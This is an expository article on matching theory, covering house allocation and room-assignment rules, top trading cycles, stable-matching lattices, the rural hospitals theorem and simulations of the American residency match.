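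The first two rows are familiar rules in which each resource keeps its first claimant. If losers claim again at once, each agent in turn gets their favorite remaining resource. If losers go to the back of the line instead, everybody makes a first claim before anybody makes a second, which reproduces the rounds of immediate acceptance with 1, 2, 3, 4 as the shared priority list. Agent 4 gains from this change because they now claim b, their first choice, before agents 2 and 3 make their second claims.

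When agents yield to the newest claimant, the advantage shifts to those who arrive later. In the third row, agent 1 takes a, loses it to agent 2 and moves to b. Agent 3 then takes a from agent 2, who takes b from agent 1, who moves to c. Finally, agent 4 takes b from agent 2, who takes c from agent 1, who is left with d. The last two to arrive get their first choices, and the first to arrive gets the worst resource. Sending losers to the back of the line, as in the fourth row, leaves agent 3 with b and agent 4 with a, although each would rather have what the other has. None of the rules that yield to the newest claimant guarantees a Pareto efficient matching, whereas Lo and Wilson prove that the four rules that keep the first claimant do.

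### Taking resources in chains

In iterative dictatorship (the fifth row), a newcomer may take any resource, including one that another agent holds. An agent who loses a resource may then take any resource that nobody has yet taken in the current chain. The chain ends when someone takes a free resource. The next newcomer then starts a new chain, with no record of what was taken in the last one.

With the lists in the example, agent 1 takes a. Agent 2 takes a from 1, who moves to b. Agent 3 takes a from 2, who takes b from 1, who moves to c. Agent 4 then takes b from 2, who takes a from 3, who takes c from 1, who is left with d. The last chain is a serial dictatorship in the order 4-2-3-1. That order wasn't set beforehand and resulted from what each agent held when agent 4 arrived.

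Wiping the records can make a procedure run forever. If Ana and Ben both want North and the record of claims on it is wiped after every claim, they can keep taking it from each other. Lo and Wilson therefore wipe the records only when somebody takes a free resource. Once taken, a resource never becomes free again, so with n resources this can happen at most n times. Between two wipes, no agent needs to claim the same resource twice, so there are at most n² claims. This limits the whole procedure to n³ claims, compared with n² when records are permanent. In the example, the rules with permanent records need about ten claims, and those that wipe records need about twenty.

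Lo and Wilson got the idea for the project from Yankee Swap, also called White Elephant, a party game in which guests take a present from the pile or from another guest. In the real game the presents are wrapped, so the players do not know their own preferences at the start.

### Which rules leave agents best off?

Lo and Wilson compared the rules in simulated markets with a random starting order. They scored the choice each agent received, with points rising in equal steps from last choice to first. They assumed that everyone reports their preferences truthfully, and measured how far each rule's total fell short of the highest total possible.

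Immediate acceptance and both rules with temporary records that keep the first claimant did substantially better than random serial dictatorship. The four rules that yield to the newest claimant did worse, but their matchings leave room for trade. Lo and Wilson then let the agents trade using top trading cycles, in which each agent in a closed loop gets the resource it wants from the next. After these trades, all four rules did better than serial dictatorship, immediate acceptance and the probabilistic serial rule, a standard method that assigns each agent a chance of getting each resource. The two with temporary records did best. Lo and Wilson suggest that efficient rules settle too early on a matching that no trade can improve, even though a quite different matching would have a higher total.

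The same two rules, with trading, also did best for the worst-off agent. As markets grew, that agent's score relative to market size rose under the new rules and fell under the old ones.

Lo and Wilson measured fairness by order bias, the largest gap in average points between any two positions in the initial line. Serial dictatorship had the most order bias. Rules that send losers to the back of the line had much less than rules that send them to the front, perhaps because waiting at the back scrambles the original order. Iterative dictatorship seemed to treat everyone alike except the last agent, who had a clear advantage. They think this could suit a group in which one member is a small child.

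Top trading cycles, the rule used in the trading step, is fair in that it gives every agent the same chance of a first choice, a second choice and so on when all preference lists are equally likely. *Balanced House Allocation* (2021) shows that, except when there are exactly three agents, it is the only rule with this property that is also efficient and under which no group of agents can gain by misreporting together.

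These welfare results depend heavily on agents reporting their preferences truthfully. Of the eight basic rules, only serial dictatorship gives agents no reason to misstate them, so real participants might well behave differently under the others. The results also depend on the strong assumption that an item's value to an agent falls by the same amount with each rank. An agent may care a great deal about getting a first choice and hardly at all about the rest.

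### What order-independence requires

The proof for deferred acceptance used three facts. First, agents work down fixed lists, and the procedure continues until no agent has a claim left to make. Second, the agents a resource finally keeps depend on which agents have claimed it, not on when they did so. Third, a resource that rejects an agent in favour of others would still reject that agent if more agents had claimed the resource.

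Immediate acceptance clearly violates the second condition. Lo and Wilson's rules with permanent records also violate it, but this is harder to see because each run is a valid run of deferred acceptance for the rankings it has produced. In the third row of the table, a ends up ranking its claimants 3, 2, 1, and b ranks them 4, 2, 1. If those rankings and c's preference for 2 over 1 were fixed in advance, the agents could claim in any order and the matching would be the same. But under the original rule, a new order creates new rankings, and the theorem only covers matchings produced from the same rankings.

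Temporary records also break the third condition, because an agent whom a resource has rejected may succeed on a second attempt. Second attempts can make the outcome depend on the order only when the resource's answer can change. *Tiered Random Matching Markets* points out that deferred acceptance remains independent of the order even if agents repeat old claims, because the resources ignore them.

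A rejection can also turn out to be mistaken when a resource's preferences depend on combinations of agents. Suppose a hospital with two posts wants a certain surgeon only if a certain anaesthetist comes too, but will take the anaesthetist alone. Both prefer this hospital to a nearby clinic. If the anaesthetist claims a post first, the hospital holds him, then holds the surgeon as well. If the surgeon claims first, the hospital rejects her and she moves to the clinic. When the anaesthetist then claims a post, the hospital holds him, and the hospital and the surgeon would both now prefer that she had the other post.

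Keeping old claims on file does not fully solve this problem. In *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism*, Hirata and Kasuya (2026) study a version of deferred acceptance in which institutions may choose from every claim they have ever received, and agents may offer to come on different terms, such as different salaries. If nothing restricts how institutions choose, the result can depend on who claims next, and an agent can end up with two places. In the hospital example, the hospital revives the surgeon's old claim when the anaesthetist arrives, although the clinic already holds the surgeon. Hirata and Kasuya rule this out with a condition called observable substitutability across agents. When a new claim arrives, an institution may revive a rejected claim only if it comes from an agent the institution already held on other terms.

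## What changes when some agents already hold a resource?

Deferred acceptance starts with every resource unassigned. A university assigning rooms for the coming year rarely starts this way, because many students already have a room and want to move only to a better one. If the assignment could leave them worse off, they may refuse to take part, and then nobody else can have their rooms. A rule for existing tenants therefore needs to guarantee that no tenant who takes part ends up with a room they like less than their current one. Economists call such a rule individually rational.

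The most common rule in American universities is a lottery with squatting rights. Each tenant first decides whether to keep their room or give it up and enter the lottery. The entrants then choose in a random order from the available rooms, as in any serial dictatorship (Sönmez and Ünver, 2011, *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources*). A tenant who enters can therefore end up with a worse room than the one they gave up. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) lists Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Harvard, Northwestern and Pennsylvania among the universities that have used this rule.

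Suppose agent 3 lives in room a, rooms b and c are vacant, and agents 1 and 2 are newcomers. Agent 1 ranks the rooms a, b, c, while agents 2 and 3 both rank them b, a, c. If agent 3 gives up a, a lottery decides the order in which the three agents choose. In the order 1, 2, 3, for example, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b, and agent 3 has to move to c. Across the six possible orders, agent 3 gets b in three, a in one and c in two. The one-in-three chance of ending up in c may well persuade agent 3 to keep a, even though agent 1 wants a and agent 3 would rather have b.

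### The rule at New House 4

New House 4 (NH4), a residence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has used its own rule since the 1980s, according to Guillen and Kesten's *Matching Markets with Mixed Ownership* (2012). The rule lets tenants enter without risking their rooms.

1. Agents choose in a fixed order, which may come from a lottery or from seniority. Each tentatively takes their favorite of the remaining rooms, including rooms that have tenants.
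2. A "squatting conflict" arises when a tenant's turn comes and every room left is worse than the tenant's own. This can happen only if somebody earlier in the order has taken the tenant's room.
3. The tenant gets their own room back for good and leaves the process. The rule erases the choice of the agent who had taken that room, along with every choice made after it.
4. Choosing starts again from the agent who has just lost the room, and the rule settles any later conflict in the same way. When no agents or no rooms remain, all the choices become final.

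In the three-agent case with the order 1, 2, 3, agent 1 takes a and agent 2 takes b. Only c is left for agent 3, who prefers a and so gets a back. Agents 1 and 2 must choose again. Agent 1 takes b, and agent 2 takes c.

### Why this is deferred acceptance

Guillen and Kesten (2007) prove in *On-Campus Housing* that NH4 always gives the same result as deferred acceptance with suitable priorities. Each room's priority list follows the choosing order, except that any tenant of that room comes first. In the example, the list for a is 3, 1, 2, while the lists for b and c are both 1, 2, 3. The order of claims does not affect the result of deferred acceptance, so the agents can claim in the choosing order.

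| Turn | NH4 | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Takes a | Claims a and holds it |
| Agent 2 | Takes b | Claims b and holds it |
| Agent 3 | Finds only c left and gets a back | Claims b, which keeps 2, then claims a and displaces 1 |
| Agent 1 again | Takes b | Claims b and displaces 2 |
| Agent 2 again | Takes c | Claims a, which keeps 3, then claims c and holds it |

The two procedures run the same way until the first conflict, because each agent in turn gets the free room it likes best. For the same reason, a serial dictatorship produces the same allocation as deferred acceptance with a shared priority list.

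In a conflict, a tenant fails to get any room they prefer to their own, then finds their own room taken. Their failed claims displaced nobody. The tenant ranks first at their own room, so they displace its holder and can never lose it. The tenant and the room then drop out, and the others can carry on as if neither had been there. Agents who chose before the displaced one would make the same choices again, since the room was free on their turn and they preferred something else. NH4 can therefore keep their choices and erase only the later ones. The same argument applies to each further conflict.

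The equivalence gives NH4 the properties of deferred acceptance. Tenants never get a room they like less than their own, because they have the highest priority for their own room. Nobody has justified envy, which here means that an agent may prefer another agent's room only if that agent comes earlier in the order or is a tenant who has kept their own room. Because deferred acceptance finds the agent-optimal stable matching, every agent likes the result at least as much as that of any other rule with these two properties.

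The allocation can still be inefficient. In the example, agent 1 has b and wants a, while agent 3 has a and wants b. Both would be better off swapping, and agent 2 would have c either way. But agent 2 also wants b and comes before agent 3 in the order, so the swap would give agent 2 a justified complaint.

### Trading places

Top trading cycles, which Lo and Wilson used for the trades in their simulations, is built around such swaps. Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974 and credited it to Gale. In its original form, every agent already has a room. An arrow runs from each agent to their favorite room and from each room to its tenant. Because the number of agents is finite, anyone who follows the arrows must eventually return to a place they have already visited, so there is at least one closed loop. Everybody in a loop gets the room their arrow points to and leaves with it. The remaining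 agents redraw their arrows among the remaining rooms, and the process repeats until nobody is left.

No tenant ends up with a worse room than their own, because their room stays in the process until they leave, and they can always keep it by forming a loop with it alone. The result is also Pareto efficient. The first agents to leave get their favorite rooms, the next get their favorites among the rest, and so on, so any improvement for a later agent would make an earlier one worse off. Sönmez and Ünver cite a 1994 theorem by Jinpeng Ma that no other rule is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof when every agent starts with a room.

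Dormitories also have newcomers and vacant rooms. For this mixed case, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed a rule in 1999 called "you request my house, I get your turn". Agents choose in order, and each gets their favorite remaining room, until somebody asks for the room of a tenant who has not yet been served. That tenant then moves just ahead of the person asking and chooses first. If the tenant asks for another tenant's room, the second tenant moves ahead of the first. A series of requests can end with someone taking a vacant room. In one of Sönmez and Ünver's examples, a newcomer asks for a tenant's room, that tenant asks for a second tenant's room, and the second tenant takes a vacant one, so all three get the rooms they asked for. The requests can also form a loop, in which each tenant wants the next one's room, and then they all trade.

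With the order 1, 2, 3, agent 1 asks for a, so agent 3 moves to the front and takes b. Agent 1 then takes a, and agent 2 gets c. Agents 1 and 3 both have their first choice. In terms of arrows, the only change from the original procedure is that a vacant room points to the agent at the head of the line. Agent 1 points to a, a to agent 3, agent 3 to b, and b back to agent 1. (Researchers often call this rule top trading cycles too.)

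In February 2019, the economist Parag Pathak suggested the same idea to MIT students as a way to help those who stay out of the process because they fear losing their rooms (The Tech, *Faculty panel discusses rooming process design exercise*, 2019).

### Why one rule cannot do everything

The three-agent case gives three different results, and each fails in a different way.

| Rule, with the order 1, 2, 3 | 1 gets | 2 gets | 3 gets | What goes wrong |
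|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship, if 3 gives up a | a | b | c | 3 does worse than their own room |
| NH4 | b | c | a | 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping |
| Request and turn | a | c | b | 2 wants b but loses it to 3, who comes later |

Guillen and Kesten use this case to prove that no rule can always be individually rational, Pareto efficient and free of justified envy. If agent 1 got b, agent 1 would prefer a and whoever had a would prefer b, so both would gain by swapping. An efficient rule must therefore give b to agent 2 or agent 3. Agent 2 wants b most and comes before agent 3, so avoiding justified envy means giving b to agent 2. Agent 3 must then keep a, because c would be worse than what they started with. That leaves c for agent 1, who has justified envy because they prefer b and come before agent 2. No allocation therefore meets all three conditions.

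The choice between NH4 and the request-and-turn rule therefore depends on whether agent 2 should be able to prevent a trade that would not change agent 2's own room. Agent 2 has a reasonable case if the order reflects years of seniority, but a much weaker one if the order was drawn at random, and losing the trade then seems hard to justify.

### Tenants who stayed out anyway

In theory, the request-and-turn rule should be more efficient if tenants take part. Chen and Sonmez (2002) found in a laboratory experiment that it was more efficient than the lottery with squatting rights. Guillen and Kesten adapted that experiment's design to compare the rule with NH4.

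The experiment took place at Harvard Business School in 2006, with five groups of twelve people under each rule. Each group had eight tenants, four newcomers, and twelve rooms of eight types. A room paid between $6 and $20, depending on its type and who received it. Each tenant's own room was between their second and seventh choice, so every tenant could gain. Participants knew only their own payoffs. Tenants chose whether to enter, then everyone who took part submitted a ranking, and then a draw set the order.

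| | NH4 | Request and turn |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who entered | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Truthful rankings among those taking part | 80% | 69% |
| Average group earnings, as a share of the maximum | 89% | 80% |

Entering was safe under both rules, so the tenants who stayed out gave up a chance of a better room and gained nothing in return. NH4 also does not, in general, give tenants better prospects than the request-and-turn rule. In the three-agent case, agent 3 gets b in three of the six possible orders under NH4 and in four under the request-and-turn rule, and keeps a in the rest.

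Guillen and Kesten think that more tenants entered under NH4 because it is easier to understand. This is plausible because a tenant can see the guarantee in one step of the rule ("if nothing better is left, you get your room back"), while under the request-and-turn rule it depends on changes to the line and on loops. However, the experiment did not test this explanation. The difference in truthful rankings was not statistically significant, so they attribute NH4's higher earnings mainly to participation. The group results fit this. The only group in which all eight tenants entered was an NH4 group, and it earned the maximum of $231. The best request-and-turn group was the one with the most tenants taking part.

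The evidence for a gap in participation is stronger than the evidence for a gap in earnings. The difference in actual earnings was statistically significant, but it was no longer significant when Guillen and Kesten recombined the participants' decisions into two million simulated groups for each rule. The simulated averages were still 89 and 81 per cent, but with so few participants the difference could easily have been chance.

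A later experiment, *Tiered Housing Allocation with Preannounced Rankings*, suggests that the advantage may not carry over to other settings. Its subjects belonged to tiers with different privileges and knew their place in the line before deciding whether to enter. Only around 40 per cent entered under each of the three rules, which were adapted forms of top trading cycles, deferred acceptance and the lottery with squatting rights. Around 90 per cent of those who entered ranked truthfully. A guarantee evidently does not persuade tenants to enter by itself, and a housing office may need to put as much effort into explaining its rule as into choosing it.

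### When people move at different times

Everyone in the laboratory received their room at once. In practice, students arrive on different days and professors vacate their offices in different months. *Discrete Resource Allocation Problems* (Ekici, 2011) shows that a plan that looks sound at the start and at the end can fail while it is being carried out.

His example has three agents and rooms x, y and z. Agent 3 lives in z, and the other rooms are vacant. From best to worst, agent 1 ranks the rooms z, y, x, agent 2 ranks them z, x, y, and agent 3 ranks them x, y, z. The plan is to give z to agent 1, x to agent 2 and y to agent 3. Agent 3 has no reason to object at the start, since it prefers y to z. Once everybody has moved, no trade can help one agent without hurting another. But if agent 2 moves into x while agent 3 is still in z, each has the other's favorite room. If they swap, both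 do better than under the plan, and agent 1 never gets z.

Ekici calls an allocation reclaim-proof if no group can gain by such trades at any stage. Members may trade the rooms they had at the start, the rooms the allocation assigns them, or some of each. He proves that an allocation is reclaim-proof exactly when the request-and-turn rule produces it under some order of agents. In the example, agent 3 gets room x under every order, so the rule cannot produce the plan that gave agent 3 room y.

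A market with imaginary prices could produce exactly the same allocations. The planner sells the vacant rooms and hands out the proceeds. Tenants can also spend the value of their own rooms, and everyone buys their favorite among the rooms they can afford. No prices could produce the failed plan. Agent 3 prefers x to y, so x would have to cost more than agent 3 can afford, and therefore more than z, which agent 3 owns. But agent 2 gets x and prefers z, so z would also have to cost more than x.

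Prices of 2 for x, 1 for y and 2 for z support a reclaim-proof alternative. Agent 3 trades z for x, agent 1 receives 2 and buys z, and agent 2 receives 1 and buys y. These two payments add up to 3, which is what the planner earns from x and y.

### School seats that come free after the match

School districts face a version of the tenant problem every year because some families turn down their seats after the assignment. In New York City, more than 80,000 students receive a public high school place in March, and about 10 per cent of them are not in a public school by September. *Dynamic Matching in School Choice* (Feigenbaum, Kanoria and colleagues, 2017) examines how to reassign those seats without moving more children than necessary.

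One proposal is a second round of deferred acceptance that treats seat-holders much as NH4 treats tenants. Each school puts the students it already has at the top of its list, so nobody has to give up a seat unless they get one they prefer. The other students follow in their original priority groups, with a lottery breaking ties within each group. The district chooses how this lottery relates to the first round's.

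Suppose six students apply to six schools with one seat each. They all rank the schools in the same order and have equal priority. In the first round, the student with the best lottery number gets the best school, the next gets the second best, and so on. The first student then leaves for a private school. The district can reassign seats using the same lottery numbers or reversed ones, and the same five seats end up full either way. With the same numbers, the second student moves to the best school, the third takes the second student's old seat, and so on, until all five remaining students have changed schools. With reversed numbers, the student at the worst school moves to the best one, and nobody else moves.

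Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that, in a model with a very large number of students, reversing the lottery for the second round gives the same overall distribution of final assignments as reusing it or drawing a new one, and moves the fewest students. The result requires the schools' relative popularity to be the same in both rounds. That would be true if students left at random, but might fail if those who left had mostly wanted the same few schools.

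In simulations with New York data from 2004–05, about 75,000 students stayed in the system. Reusing the lottery moved about 7,200 of them, and reversing it moved fewer than 3,100. Students did about equally well overall under both approaches.

A district could reduce moves more simply by offering the empty seats first to students who received nothing in the first round. But families could then list only their favorite schools in that round, knowing they would have priority in the second if they got no seat. Feigenbaum and colleagues also reject top trading cycles for this purpose. They think a child can reasonably have a right to attend a school without a right to trade that place away. Top trading cycles is also strategy-proof for tenants whose existing rooms are given, whereas students can influence which seat they bring to the second round through the list they submit in the first.

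### When both sides are bound

Unlike a room, a firm has preferences over who fills its position, so it may be unwilling to release a worker under contract before it has found a better one. Doe (2025), in *Essays in Matching Theory*, studies markets in which some workers and firms start with agreements that neither side can break alone. Both sides of such an agreement need a guarantee that they will not end up with a worse match.

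In his main example, workers 1, 2 and 4 have contracts with firms A, B and D, while worker 3 and firm C are free. Each firm has one post. Worker 1 ranks the firms B, A, C, D, and the other workers rank them A, B, C, D. Firm A ranks the workers 3, 2, 1, 4, and the other firms rank them 3, 1, 2, 4. Worker 3 and firm A are each other's first choice, so every stable matching pairs them. But A and B are the top two firms for both worker 1 and worker 2, who have contracts with them. If worker 3 takes A, only one of them can have B and the other must do worse than their contract promises, so no stable matching can honor all the contracts.

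Doe therefore limits who may object to a matching. A group can overturn a matching only if it includes the contract partner of every member who has one, and if the change makes at least one member better off and none worse off. His "agreeable core" is the set of matchings that no such group can overturn and that leave nobody worse off than under their contract. He proves that at least one such matching always exists and that a two-stage procedure finds one.

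The first stage is deferred acceptance with two restrictions. A worker under contract may not make a claim until their firm receives a claim from a worker it prefers, and a firm must take its own worker back if they return. In the example, worker 3 claims A, which frees worker 1 to claim B. This frees worker 2 to claim A, but A prefers worker 3, so worker 2 returns to B. That displaces worker 1, who returns to A and displaces worker 3. Worker 3 then claims B, is rejected, and ends up at C. Worker 4 can never make a claim because no one claims D.

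All three contracts are now back in place, and the second stage uses top trading cycles to find trades among them. A worker may point to another worker's firm only if that firm prefers him to its current worker. Worker 1 wants firm B, worker 2 wants firm A, and both firms would also gain from the exchange, so it goes ahead. Worker 3 and firm A would still rather have each other, but A needs worker 1 to release it. Worker 1 will do so only if he gets B, and worker 2 will release B only if he gets A.

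If nobody has a contract, the agreeable core is the set of stable matchings, and the first stage of Doe's procedure is ordinary deferred acceptance. Doe suggests using the procedure when some doctors accept hospital posts before the official match, with those early agreements as the starting point. Any rule that always selects from the agreeable core will sometimes reward a worker for misstating his preferences, which deferred acceptance and top trading cycles never do. Under Doe's procedure, only a worker who has a contract and takes part in both stages can gain this way, and he would need to predict which trades the second stage will make.

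## How many stable matchings are there, and who gains from the choice?

Even when nobody has a contract at the start, a market can have several stable matchings. Deferred acceptance finds the one that is best for the agents if the agents make claims, and the one that is best for the resources if the resources make offers. A clearinghouse therefore has to choose which side proposes. In theory this choice can affect almost everybody, but in the American residency match it affected about one applicant in a thousand.

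### Three stable matchings out of six

Gale and Shapley give an example with three agents and three resources that have one place each.

| Agent | Ranks resources | Resource | Ranks agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | A, B, C | A | β, γ, α |
| β | B, C, A | B | γ, α, β |
| γ | C, A, B | C | α, β, γ |

There are six ways to match everybody, and three of them are stable.

| Matching | Agents get | Resources get | Blocking pair |
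|---|---|---|---|
| α–A, β–B, γ–C | First choices | Last choices | None |
| α–B, β–C, γ–A | Second choices | Second choices | None |
| α–C, β–A, γ–B | Last choices | First choices | None |
| α–A, β–C, γ–B | One of each | One of each | γ and A |
| α–B, β–A, γ–C | One of each | One of each | β and C |
| α–C, β–B, γ–A | One of each | One of each | α and B |

The first matching is stable because every agent has their first choice, and the third because every resource has the agent it ranks first. In the second, each agent would rather have their first choice, but that resource ranks them last.

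When the agents make the claims, they all get their first choices in a single stage, and the same is true of the resources when they make the offers. Neither version produces the matching that gives everybody their second choice.

### Why the best for one side is the worst for the other

The example is extreme because the higher an agent ranks a resource, the lower the resource ranks the agent. But the two sides always have opposing preferences over stable matchings, whatever their rankings. According to Roth, Donald Knuth in 1976 credited the argument used in the proof to the mathematician John Conway. The argument is easiest to follow when there are equal numbers of agents and resources, each resource has one place, and all lists are complete.

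Take any two stable matchings, red and blue, and let each agent point to whichever of their two resources they prefer. No two agents point to the same resource. Suppose agents i and j both point to s, which is i's red resource and j's blue one. If s ranks i above j, then i and s block the blue matching, where s has j and i has something worse. If s ranks j above i, then j and s block the red matching in the same way. Both matchings are stable, so neither can happen.

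The pointers therefore form a matching, which every agent likes at least as much as both red and blue. This matching is also stable. If i and s blocked it, i would prefer s to both its red and its blue resource, and s would prefer i to its current agent, who is also its agent in red or in blue. So i and s would also block whichever of red or blue gives s that agent, which contradicts that matching's stability.

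This improvement for the agents makes the resources worse off. If agent i prefers their red resource s to their blue one, then s must prefer its blue agent to i, since otherwise i and s would block the blue matching. Each resource therefore ends up with the worse of its two agents. If each agent instead points to the worse of their two resources, the result is another stable matching, in which each resource has the better of its two agents.

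Two small markets illustrate the argument. Suppose α prefers A to B and β prefers B to A, while A prefers β and B prefers α. Agents γ and δ are in the same position with C and D, and everyone ranks the other group last. Each group can be matched in favor of its agents or its resources, so there are four stable matchings. Let the red matching favor α and β but not γ and δ, and let the blue matching do the reverse. Agents α and β prefer red, while γ and δ prefer blue. If each agent points to the better of its red and blue resources, all four agents get their first choice. If each points to the worse, all four resources get their first choice.

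Mathematicians call this kind of order a lattice. Two matchings in it may not be comparable, but there is always a nearest one above both and a nearest one below both. The agent-optimal stable matching is at the top. Every agent whose match differs in another stable matching prefers the agent-optimal one, so every resource whose match differs prefers the other. The agent-optimal matching is therefore the worst stable matching for the resources, and the one at the bottom is the best for the resources and the worst for the agents.

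### Vacancies that no stable matching can fill

Rural hospitals in the United States often cannot fill all their residency posts. When the residency match needed a new algorithm in the 1990s, one question was whether it could send them more doctors. A theorem that Roth had published in 1986, now known as the rural hospitals theorem, rules this out for any algorithm that produces stable matchings. It assumes strict rankings, and that a hospital always gains by replacing one of its doctors with a better-ranked one. It has two parts:

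- Every stable matching employs the same doctors and fills the same number of posts at each hospital.
- A hospital with an empty post in one stable matching gets exactly the same doctors in all of them.

For the first part, we can treat each post as a separate hospital. Every doctor who has a job in the stable matching that is worst for doctors also has one in the stable matching that is best for them. By the same reasoning, every post filled in the best matching for doctors is also filled in the worst, which is the best for hospitals. In any matching, the number of employed doctors equals the number of filled posts, so the two matchings must have the same employed doctors and the same filled posts. The same comparison works for every stable matching in between.

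The second part follows from the first. A hospital with an empty post in one stable matching has an empty post in all of them, including the one that is worst for doctors. Suppose another stable matching gives this hospital a doctor it doesn't have in the worst one. That doctor would prefer the hospital to their place in the worst matching, and the hospital has room, so the two would form a blocking pair and the worst matching would not be stable. The worst matching therefore already gives the hospital every doctor it has in any other stable matching. Since the hospital fills the same number of posts in each, the doctors are the same.

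Choosing a different stable matching can change which doctors a popular hospital gets, but it cannot give a hospital with a vacancy one more doctor or a better one. A planner who wants to help rural hospitals has to make them more attractive to doctors, cut posts elsewhere or give up stability.

### How large the set can be

The example with two small markets extends to any size. If n agents are split into n/2 separate pairs, each pair has two stable matchings, so the whole market has 2^(n/2). For 40 agents that is more than a million. Other constructions give more, with the number growing roughly as 2.28^n. With 16 agents and 16 resources, one such construction makes more than 195,000 of the about 21 trillion possible matchings stable.

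The largest possible number of stable matchings is 10 for four agents and four resources, 16 for five of each, 48 for six and 85 for seven. Nobody knows the exact maximum for eight or more. In *A Sub-3^n Upper Bound on the Number of Stable Matchings*, Kawarabayashi, Wada and Yoneda (2026) proved that the maximum for n agents and n resources is below 2.999^n, which is about 43 million for 16 agents. The first bound of this exponential form, from 2018, was 2^(17n). A 2021 paper reported a bound of 3.55^n, but Kawarabayashi and colleagues found an error in its final calculation and corrected the bound to about 4.01^n.

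Their proof starts at the agent-optimal matching and moves down the lattice by "rotations", in which a group of agents pass their resources round a loop and each gets one they like less. In the three-by-three example, one rotation turns the first matching into the second and another turns the second into the third. Some rotations can happen only after others, and those that involve a given agent always come in the same order. A list of how many rotations each agent has been through therefore identifies the matching.

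We now pick a stable matching at random and reveal these numbers for one agent after another, in random order. Each number limits what the later ones can be. If, when an agent's turn comes, the logarithm of the number of values still possible is at most δ on average, there are at most e^(δn) stable matchings. A first estimate of δ, about 1.204, gives a bound of 3.332^n. The rest of the proof shows that agents whose numbers are hard to predict must be offset by others whose numbers are easier to predict.

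When a market has many stable matchings, a compromise between the two sides is hard to find. A clearinghouse might want the stable matching in which the two sides do about equally well, such as the one that gives everybody a second choice. The stable matching that is best for either side is easy to compute, but finding the stable matching with the smallest gap between the two sides' total ranks is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every market.

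### Who gained in the residency match

From the early 1950s, the American residency match used a version in which the hospitals made the offers. By 1995 many students suspected that this version favored hospitals at students' expense, and the match's board commissioned a new algorithm in which applicants make the claims. Roth and Peranson ran both versions on the lists applicants and hospitals had submitted in five earlier years, and reported the results in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*. Each year's match filled about 20,000 posts.

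| Year | Applicants whose match changed | Did better when applicants claim | Did better when hospitals offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1994 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

In a market that fitted the theory exactly, no applicant could do better when hospitals make the offers than when applicants do. Some applicants did better in this match because it also handles couples and linked posts. The rural hospitals theorem does not strictly apply either, but only two applicants in the five years got a job under one version but not the other.

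The separate match for thoracic surgery has no such complications. Over five years, the choice of version would have affected four applicants in total. In three of those years both versions gave the same result, so there was only one stable matching.

The board nevertheless voted in May 1997 to let the applicants make the claims, and the new version first ran in 1998. Roth and Peranson report that the decision was influenced by the argument that the few applicants affected could gain much more than the hospitals lost. A hospital may see little difference between its seventh and seventeenth candidates, while an applicant may care a great deal about living in Seattle instead of Miami. Student organizations had also lobbied hard for the change.

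### Short lists

Roth and Peranson simulated markets with random preferences to find out why so few matches changed. When every applicant ranked every post, the share of applicants with different matches under the two versions rose with the size of the market, passing 90 per cent at 1,000 applicants. When each applicant ranked only 15 posts, the share fell as the market grew, to below 0.1 per cent with more than 10,000 applicants. Real applicants can attend only a limited number of interviews, and most list no more than 15 programs. The simulated lists were truthful and gave a similar figure to the real ones, which counters the suspicion that few real matches changed only because people had already misstated their preferences.

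A chain of rejections shows why few resources can get a better agent in another stable matching when agents' lists are short. To test a resource s, we start from the agent-optimal matching and have s drop its agent. That agent claims the next resource on their list, perhaps displacing another agent, who does the same. If the chain comes back to s with an agent it prefers, there is another stable matching. If the chain first reaches an empty place or an agent with nothing left to claim, s already had the best agent it could get in any stable matching. With short lists, many places stay empty and many agents soon run out of options, so few chains get back to s.

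Immorlica and Mahdian proved in 2005 that if one side has short random preference lists and each resource has one place, the share of participants with more than one stable match shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Kojima and Pathak extended the result in 2009 to schools with many seats.

### Average ranks when the sides are equal

The simulations with complete lists agree with a calculation for a market with n agents and n resources, where each resource has one place and every ranking is random. An agent's next claim is equally likely to go to any resource they have not yet tried. The procedure ends as soon as every resource has received a claim, because each resource then holds one agent and no agent is left unmatched.

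This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get all n different coupons when each packet contains one at random. When m coupons are missing, the next packet contains a new one with probability m/n, so the collector needs n/m packets on average to find it. Adding up the waits from m = n down to m = 1 gives

n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ n ln n.

Agents make slightly fewer claims than this because they never claim the same resource twice. An agent who makes five claims ends up with their fifth choice, so the average agent gets about their (ln n)th choice.

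Each resource also receives about ln n claims on average and keeps the best. The best of m randomly chosen agents has an average rank of (n + 1)/(m + 1). Since m is about ln n, a resource gets roughly its (n/ln n)th choice. The estimate is rough because some resources receive many claims and others only one or two.

For n = 1,000, the sum gives about 7,485 claims, or 7.5 per agent, and n/ln n is about 145. In simulations by Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, the averages were 7.4 for the side that makes the claims and 137.3 for the other side. Switching sides would therefore move the average agent from about their 7th choice to about their 137th, and 94.5 per cent of agents have more than one stable match. (A 137th choice out of 1,000 is still in the top 14 per cent of the list, so the loss may be smaller than it sounds.)

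### One participant too many

These results depend on the two sides being exactly equal in size. Ashlagi and colleagues kept the number of agents at 1,000 and varied the number of resources. The averages below cover only agents who got a place.

| Resources | Average choice when agents claim | Average choice when resources offer | Agents with more than one stable match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 203.8 | 207.5 | 1.9% |
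| 999 | 136.2 | 155.1 | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 137.3 | 94.5% |
| 1,001 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 12.2% |
| 1,010 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 2.0% |

Adding or removing a single resource affects agents' outcomes more than changing who makes the claims. A group of 1,000 agents does well with 1,001 resources even if the resources make the offers, and badly with 999 even if the agents make the claims. When the agents claim from 999 resources, one agent is still without a place after every resource has received a claim. The procedure therefore continues until some agent has been rejected by all 999, and the extra claims push many of the others down their lists.

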